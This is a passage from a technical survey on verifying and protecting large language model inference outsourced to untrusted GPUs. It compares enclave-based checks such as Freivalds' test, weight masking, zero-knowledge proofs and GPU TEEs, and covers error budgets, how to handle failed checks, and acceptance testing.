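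Merbaum and colleagues ran MOSAIC's code with Qwen2.5-72B on H200 GPUs. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, roughly twice as much as the original 16-bit weights, so MOSAIC needed three untrusted GPUs. It generated about 1.8 tokens per second. Each token took 43 milliseconds on the trusted GPU and 479 milliseconds on the untrusted GPUs. Maverick, with one untrusted GPU, generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast, but it does not hide the weights, and its times do not include preparing the masks.

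The trusted side of MOSAIC could probably add Freivalds' check, which requires only a matrix product with a single correct answer. The noise would not interfere with the check if the trusted side adds that noise before sending the data. The check would add little time per token, since each token already takes more than half a second.

Some designs hide the weights by splitting them between machines. *VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a home camera that borrows computing power from other devices, such as a games console and a laptop. The camera does the enclave's job. It masks the weights and combines results from several devices to cancel the mask. For example, if W is the weights and R is the mask, one device could multiply by W + R and another by R, and the camera would subtract the second result from the first. Neither device can learn W alone, but this does not hide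 the weights if the devices cooperate or one adversary controls both.

VeriSplit checks results much as AFTune does. The devices commit to their intermediate results with hashes, and the camera recomputes some of those results after the inference. VeriSplit reduced latency by 28% to 83% compared with running the model on the camera's own hardware, depending on the device and the protections used.

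TwinShield aims to protect inputs, weights and integrity at once for transformers, including the attention step. It hides the non-linear steps by combining scalar masks with permutations. Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider this combination ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, and note that it comes without a security proof.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that hides the user's inputs and verifies the results, but it is for models whose weights are already public. Merbaum and colleagues report that the protocol needs much less storage than Maverick but relies on two servers that do not collude.

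| System | Integrity | Inputs hidden from host | Weights hidden from host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | yes | optional | no |
| SOTER | only if the host cannot recognise test inputs | not a goal | weakly, by a scalar mask |
| DarKnight | yes, if the GPUs do not pool their data | yes, on the same condition | no |
| VeriAttn | yes, within a tolerance | no | no |
| Maverick | yes | optional | no, but an extension would hide them |
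| MOSAIC | no | yes | yes |
| TwinShield | yes | intended, without a full proof | intended, without a full proof |
| VeriSplit | for the parts the camera recomputes | optional | yes, if the devices do not collude |

Maverick's extension comes closest to offering all three against a single dishonest host, with a proof for each. Merbaum and colleagues did not include it in their speed tests, so its running time for a full language model is unclear.

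### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone who holds a secret convince others that a statement is true without revealing the secret. A model provider can publish a commitment to its weights and then prove, without a TEE, that an answer came from the committed model. However, the machine that produces the proof needs access to the weights, so the proof hides them from the customer but not from the accelerator. This suits a provider that runs its own model on its own GPUs, but does not help a company that wants to keep its weights from the host.

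SafetyNets, an early proof system for neural networks published in 2017, hid neither weights nor inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that such systems also had to replace the usual non-linear functions with quadratic ones, which can make a model less accurate. Tramèr and Boneh estimate that SafetyNets had at most 1/200 of the throughput of running the whole network in SGX. They also cite work on proofs for general computations, in which the untrusted chip had to be more than two decades ahead of the trusted one before outsourcing saved any effort.

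Proofs have become much faster since then. In 2024, zkLLM could prove one inference of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. Anthropic's FlashProve takes about a minute to prove one token of the much larger Llama 4.

An enclave that can hold the weights would save little time by verifying that proof, which takes 21 seconds. Llama 4 uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, so at the CPU speed that Chen and colleagues list, the enclave could compute the matrix products for the whole 1,024-token prompt itself in about 29 seconds. The GPU would also have to do a lot of extra work to produce the proof. A proof is more useful to a customer who doesn't trust any TEE.

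The gap is also large for a single matrix. Merbaum and colleagues compared methods of checking a product with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, using the same large finite field for each and counting both the server's and the verifier's time. A general proof system took 82 seconds, a specialised one took 1.06 seconds, and Maverick's check took 0.42 seconds. Maverick is faster mostly because its server only has to do the multiplication.

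### GPUs with their own TEE

If the GPU has a TEE, the owner can load the weights onto it without masking them. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes such a design for serving language models. The trusted software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Users first verify by remote attestation that the protection is active. The virtual machine then has exclusive control of the GPU and exchanges data with it over an encrypted connection. The host never sees the inputs or the weights, and it cannot change the results without breaking the TEE.

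This reduces speed far less than masking does. Chrapek and colleagues, who measured the overhead of CPU TEEs, also tested an NVIDIA H100 with its TEE on. Throughput was 4% to 8% lower than with the TEE off, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Workloads that move a lot of data between the CPU and the GPU slow down more.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. As Liu and colleagues point out, mature support for GPU TEEs is largely limited to NVIDIA's recent server GPUs, so much of the hardware now in use lacks it, including most devices in people's homes. In a data centre that has only a few GPUs with TEEs, a trusted GPU could pass work to ordinary ones, as in MOSAIC and Maverick. The trusted GPU would then have to do the masking and checking that the enclave otherwise does.

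A GPU TEE may also offer weaker protection against physical attacks. Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that NVIDIA has published few details, which makes the security hard to analyse, and that by some accounts the GPU's memory is not encrypted. The encrypted connection protects data only while it travels between the CPU and the GPU. Reading the memory inside a GPU package is harder than tapping a server's memory modules, as the TEE.fail attack does, but if the memory is unencrypted, an attacker who succeeds can read the data.

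The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's. If an intruder used stolen attestation keys to fake a confidential virtual machine, the owner would send it the weights, and the GPU's TEE could not prevent this.

A TEE also does not prevent a GPU from making mistakes. Attestation verifies the identity of the hardware and software, so a GPU with a faulty circuit can pass it and still return a wrong product. Freivalds' check would detect that error with little extra computation. The enclave would not have to mask the weights, because the GPU is permitted access to them.

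## Setting the error target and handling a failed check

With two repetitions, the precomputed check of the down-projection misses a wrong result at most about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Running a language model takes hundreds of such checks per token, and an enclave may run for months. The risk of accepting a wrong result over that time depends on how many the host can try, which depends on what the enclave does after a failed check.

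### From one layer to the final answer

The enclave computes the first layer's input from the user's text, so this input is correct. If the host's product for that layer is correct, the second layer's input is too, because the enclave applies the non-linear step itself. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the scores for the next token. The answer can therefore be wrong only if at least one wrong product passed its check. The keys and values of earlier tokens must also be correct, so an enclave that keeps them in the host's memory to save space must authenticate them whenever it reads them back.

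The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Tramèr and Boneh use this rule to add up the errors of a network's layers. For 50 layers with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ each, the total is 50 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in 22 billion.

This bound is valid but looser than necessary for an enclave that stops at the first failure. Correct products pass whatever the secret vector r is, so the host has learned nothing about r when it returns its first wrong product. That product therefore passes with probability at most ε, the soundness error of one check. If it fails, the enclave stops, so the host can't try again. The chance that the enclave ever accepts a wrong result is therefore at most ε, however many layers and tokens it checks. With Slalom's settings, this limit is 1 in 1.1 trillion.

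### The total over a billion tokens

LLaMA-3 8B multiplies by 224 matrices per token, so a billion tokens require 224 billion checks. Suppose that after a failure the enclave discards the wrong product, obtains a correct one and continues. The host can then return a wrong product every time, and the errors add up to

224 × 10⁹ × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20.

The host has up to a 20% chance of getting at least one wrong result accepted. If the enclave draws fresh vectors for every check, the bound drops to 18%, which is 1 − (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰)^(224 × 10⁹).

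Other rules fall between these two extremes. The enclave can abandon the current response after a failure but keep serving other requests. A billion tokens make up 2 million responses of 500 tokens, so the host gets at most 2 million attempts. Alternatively, the enclave can stop completely and let an operator restart it up to ten times, which gives the host 11 attempts. The table shows the highest chance that the host gets at least one wrong result accepted.

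| After a failure, the enclave | Attempts | One repetition | Two repetitions | Three repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues | 224 billion | practically certain | 20% | 1 in 5 million |
| abandons the response | 2 million | 85% or more | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 580 billion |
| stops, with up to ten restarts | 11 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| stops for good | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

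An enclave that always continues after a failed check needs four repetitions of the check to keep the total error probability below one in a billion. One that abandons the response needs three, and one that stops altogether needs two. Each repetition adds 2.6 million multiplications per token, about 0.04% of the computation it checks, so there is little reason to limit them.

A larger field can replace some repetitions. The trusted module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, which gives a single Freivalds test an error probability of about 2⁻⁶¹. Over 224 billion attempts, the total error probability would be about 1 in 10 million. If the GPU returns exact integers, only the enclave has to calculate in the larger field.

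The same paper sets its error target for a whole session: over up to 2³² batches, the total probability of accepting a wrong one must stay below 2⁻¹²⁸. Its main check uses secret authentication tags instead of Freivalds' test, and a wrong batch passes with probability at most (2/p)ᵗ, where t is the number of tags. Two tags would give a session total of about 2⁻⁸⁸, so the designers use three, which give about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

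### The order of operations

These figures assume that the enclave checks exactly the numbers it later uses. An attacker who can change the numbers between the check and their use can bypass the check. The paper on function secret sharing, which splits a secret function between two servers so that neither learns it, treats this as one of its main threats. Its module "freezes" the GPU's data before deriving any random numbers for the check. An enclave can follow the same order.

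1. It copies the returned product into private memory. Otherwise the host could overwrite the product after the check.
2. It fixes which request, token and layer the product belongs to, and takes the matching input from private memory. It also rejects products of the wrong length and numbers outside the field's range. Otherwise a product could pass for an input that the enclave never sent.
3. Only then does it draw the secret vector, or apply one that it has kept secret. A host that knew the vector could choose errors that cancel.
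4. It finishes all repetitions before it reacts, so that the timing does not reveal which vector exposed the error.
5. It uses only the copied numbers, and releases nothing that depends on them until the check has passed.

The modulo 7 example shows what the first two steps prevent. For the input (3, 4), the correct output is (3, 6). Suppose the enclave checks this output in the shared region and accepts it. If the host then changes the 6 to a 2 before the enclave reads the output again, the enclave continues with a wrong result, no matter how many repetitions the check used.

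The host can also attack the input by replacing (3, 4) in the shared region with the previous token's input, (1, 2), and returning that token's output, (4, 4). If the enclave reads the input back from the shared region, it gets 6 on both sides of the test with r = (2, 3) and accepts the stale result. If it uses its private copy of (3, 4) instead, it gets 3 on one side and 6 on the other, and stops.

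Copying the accelerator's results into private memory before checking them takes little time. The outputs of all 224 products for one token take up 5.5 MB at four bytes per number. Chen and colleagues measured 32 GB/s between shared and private memory, and at that speed the copy takes 0.17 milliseconds. VeriAttn also copies the GPU's results before checking them.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* describes two shortcuts that do not freeze a buffer: a hash supplied by the host and a hardware signal that a transfer has finished. The host can still change the buffer after either one. The paper's module has only 256 KB of private memory for frozen data. It encrypts and authenticates larger batches, stores them outside, and keeps a hash and page counters inside so that the host cannot substitute an older page. An enclave with little memory could do the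 same.

The module also records each operation's stage and blocks any output that has not passed its check. The certificate it issues with each output covers the session, the recipient and a hash of the output. An enclave needs similar protection on its connection to the user, or the host could deliver an old verified answer in reply to a new request. Encrypting each answer together with its request number prevents this.

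### Checking each token or the whole response

In Maverick, the verifier can check each token before the user sees it, or use running totals to check the whole response at the end. Running totals are the natural choice for the prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces no output for the user until it has processed them.

Waiting brings little benefit for the response, raising throughput by at most 8% in the tests by Merbaum and colleagues. An enclave running LLaMA-3 8B would gain even less, because its precomputed check takes about 1% as long as generating the token on the GPU.

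An immediate check also requires no extra exchange of data, because the enclave already has to wait for each product before it can compute the next input. Two distant machines that check a result together do need extra exchanges. In the function-secret-sharing paper's performance model, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, one query to the language model BERT-Base takes 89.7 seconds with checks and 50.5 seconds without.

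The main drawback of delaying the check is that people or programs may act on text that later fails it. A program that sends emails or runs code on the model's instructions should wait for the check to finish before acting. A late check also gives less information about a fault. The totals show which layer has the fault but not which token, and the enclave may already have discarded the individual products.

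Delaying the check can also leak information about inputs that the enclave hides from the host. Suppose the host adds a small error to one output. Whether this changes the next token depends on how close the two best scores are, which in turn depends on the hidden data. If the change makes the response end sooner, the host can tell from the number of tokens it processes, so it learns something about that data before the check fails. The function-secret-sharing paper calls this kind of leak selective failure and concludes that "blindly delayed checking is not justified". An immediate check stops the error before it has a visible effect.

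### Accident or tampering

In exact arithmetic, a failed check proves that the product is wrong but doesn't show why. The enclave can find out more by computing the product itself, which takes about 0.23 milliseconds for one token in the down-projection. It can then subtract the correct product from the host's to get the error in each of the 4,096 outputs.

The pattern of errors suggests a cause. One wrong output or a block of zeros could come from a faulty circuit. Small errors in nearly every output suggest that the GPU used an 8-bit copy of the weights, and an exact match with the previous token's output suggests that it returned old data from a buffer. The operator can repeat the product on the same GPU and on another one. If the error recurs on only one of them, that GPU is probably faulty.

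Diagnosing a hardware fault doesn't rule out tampering, because a dishonest host can imitate a faulty circuit. The enclave should therefore count every failure as an attack when it calculates the remaining risk. The diagnosis is still useful for deciding whether to replace a GPU.

With two repetitions of the check, the enclave can tolerate many accidental failures. Suppose an honest GPU gets one product in 10 billion wrong. It would then fail about 22 checks per billion tokens, so an enclave that stopped permanently after the first failure would last 45 million tokens on average. If the enclave instead tolerates 100 failures, the host gets at most 101 attempts to pass off a wrong product, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 11 billion. After each failure, the enclave can compute the product itself, so the user still gets the response.

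### When to replace the secrets

In a large finite field, a few rejections reveal almost nothing about r. Replacing r after a failed check is a precaution, and it takes about 28 milliseconds for LLaMA-3 8B if the weights are in memory.

With a floating-point tolerance, rejections reveal much more about the enclave's vectors, so the enclave has to replace them after every failure, including false alarms. This takes little time if false alarms are rare. At one false alarm per thousand responses, 2 million responses lead to 2,000 replacements. For LLaMA-3 8B, each replacement takes 28 milliseconds, so the total is about a minute.

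The module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* is stricter. After any failure, it withholds all pending outputs, ends the current period of operation and never reuses the random values it had set aside. Some of those values mask private data, and using a mask twice would reveal the difference between two inputs. An enclave that masks its inputs should also use a new mask for every retry.

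A limit on failures works only if the host cannot reset it. The host can restart the enclave at any time and restore old copies of its files, so a counter stored in one offers no protection. The function-secret-sharing paper requires either a trusted counter that cannot go backwards or a newly attested session with new keys. For an enclave, the user or the server that supplies the model's decryption key could keep the count, since it has to verify every new session anyway.

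Drawing a new r at every start slows the host down even without a reliable counter. If each attempt takes 28 milliseconds, the host can make about 36 per second, or 1.1 billion in a year. With two repetitions, its chance of succeeding within that year is about 1 in 1,000.

### Retries that bias the answer

Language models often choose the next token at random, giving tokens with higher scores a better chance. In a design that does not hide the inputs, the host learns which token was chosen when the enclave sends out the next input. If the enclave makes a new random choice after every failed check, whoever controls the host can return wrong products on purpose until the enclave chooses a token they want.

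Suppose the answer to a question begins with "yes" 20% of the time. With ten retries, the host can raise this to 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. No check detects the manipulation, because every product the enclave accepts is correct. The enclave can prevent it by fixing a secret random seed for each request, so that a retry produces the same token. Merbaum and colleagues note that choosing tokens with a seed agreed in advance adds no overhead.

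### Denial of service

No check can force the host to answer. The function-secret-sharing paper lists denial of service as an attack it does not prevent, and Chen and colleagues exclude it from VeriAttn's threat model. If a GPU fails or keeps returning wrong results, an enclave that holds the weights can run LLaMA-3 8B by itself, but more slowly. This fallback doesn't help against a hostile host, which also controls the enclave's processor time and network connection, so the user's only remedy in that case is to switch providers.

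If the host sees the inputs, it can also block only the answers on a certain subject. This never gives the user a wrong answer, but the set of answers that arrive may be misleading.

### Acceptance tests

Running an implementation on correct results says nothing about what it detects, because a program that accepts everything would pass. Developers have to supply wrong results on purpose. Chen and colleagues ran the attention step normally and changed the GPU's results just before the enclave checked them, a method that works for any check. For the down-projection, the tests should include:

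- Single errors. Change each of the 4,096 outputs in turn by 1, which would expose a loop that skips the last few. Then change two outputs by 1 and −1, which would expose a "random" vector whose entries are all equal. Also add p to an output to test the range check.
- Wrong weights. Use an 8-bit copy, another block's down-projection, an older version of the model and a matrix with one altered weight. In the last case, the input that this weight multiplies must not be zero, or the product will be correct and should pass.
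- Stale results. Return the previous token's output, another user's output and all zeros. Also run a program that keeps overwriting the shared region during the check. The enclave may stop or give the correct answer, but it must never use an overwritten number.
- Wrong order. Request an output before the check has finished, and restart the enclave with old files after a failure.

With two repetitions, the 4,096 single-error tests take only about 151 million multiplications, so developers can run them after every code change. Such tests have to cover the check itself. In the function-secret-sharing paper, a reference implementation of the module passed all 22 unit tests but left out the optional Freivalds check.

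Ordinary trials cannot confirm an error probability as small as 2⁻⁴⁰. If an implementation detects all 1,000 errors in a test, developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of errors. They can get better evidence by deliberately weakening the check. Suppose they use one repetition and draw the entries of r from only seven values, one of which is 0. A single altered output then passes exactly when its entry in r is 0. In 1,000 trials with a new r each time, the check should miss about 143 errors, and the count should almost always fall between 110 and 176. A count far outside this range would indicate a fault in the random numbers or the comparison.

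Developers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the check on honest responses. If the check uses exact arithmetic, even one false alarm means that there is a bug or a faulty GPU. If it allows a tolerance, developers should test every type of GPU, software version and batch size that the service will use, because each can change the order of additions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand honest responses fail, they need about 3,000 that were not used to set the tolerance, and all of them must pass. Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on one type of GPU, so their results do not show whether the same tolerance would suit others.

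### The checks compared

For a model that runs in exact arithmetic with fixed weights, the precomputed check is the best choice because it requires the least work of the checks that remain secure when the host controls every accelerator. The other checks are mainly useful when the precomputed check's assumptions do not hold. The table shows each check applied to the down-projection, where computing the product in the enclave takes 58.7 million multiplications per token. The error is the chance that a check misses one wrong product.

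| Check | What it detects | Error | Enclave's multiplications per token | Extra accelerator work | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check of a 512-token prompt, two repetitions | any wrong output | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 266,000 | none | exact arithmetic, secret vectors |
| Precomputed check, two repetitions | any wrong output | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 36,864 | none | exact arithmetic, fixed weights, vectors that stay secret |
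| Maverick's check with fresh vectors, two rounds | any wrong output | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | 980,000 | none | exact arithmetic, correctly prepared data |
| Running totals over a 500-token response, two pairs | any wrong output, but only at the end | about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ | 272,000 | none | exact arithmetic, secret random factors |
| Gaussian check, ten vectors | errors well above the tolerance | 1 in 100 billion at 10 times the tolerance, 2.2% at the tolerance | 184,320 | none | suitable tolerance, new vectors after every failure |
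| One test input per token, made from ten stored pairs | cheating on many inputs | 1 in 2 | 184,320 | one product per token | host cannot recognise tests (false for SOTER) |
| Two GPUs | accidental errors, or one dishonest GPU | none if one GPU is honest | none | one product per token | GPUs do not collude and round identically |
| DarKnight, three tokens on five GPUs | errors from some of the GPUs | 1 in 34 million | 128,000 | two products per three tokens | exact arithmetic, GPUs do not pool their data |
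| Recomputing a random 1% of products | cheating on many products | 99% | 587,000 on average | none | host cannot predict the sample |
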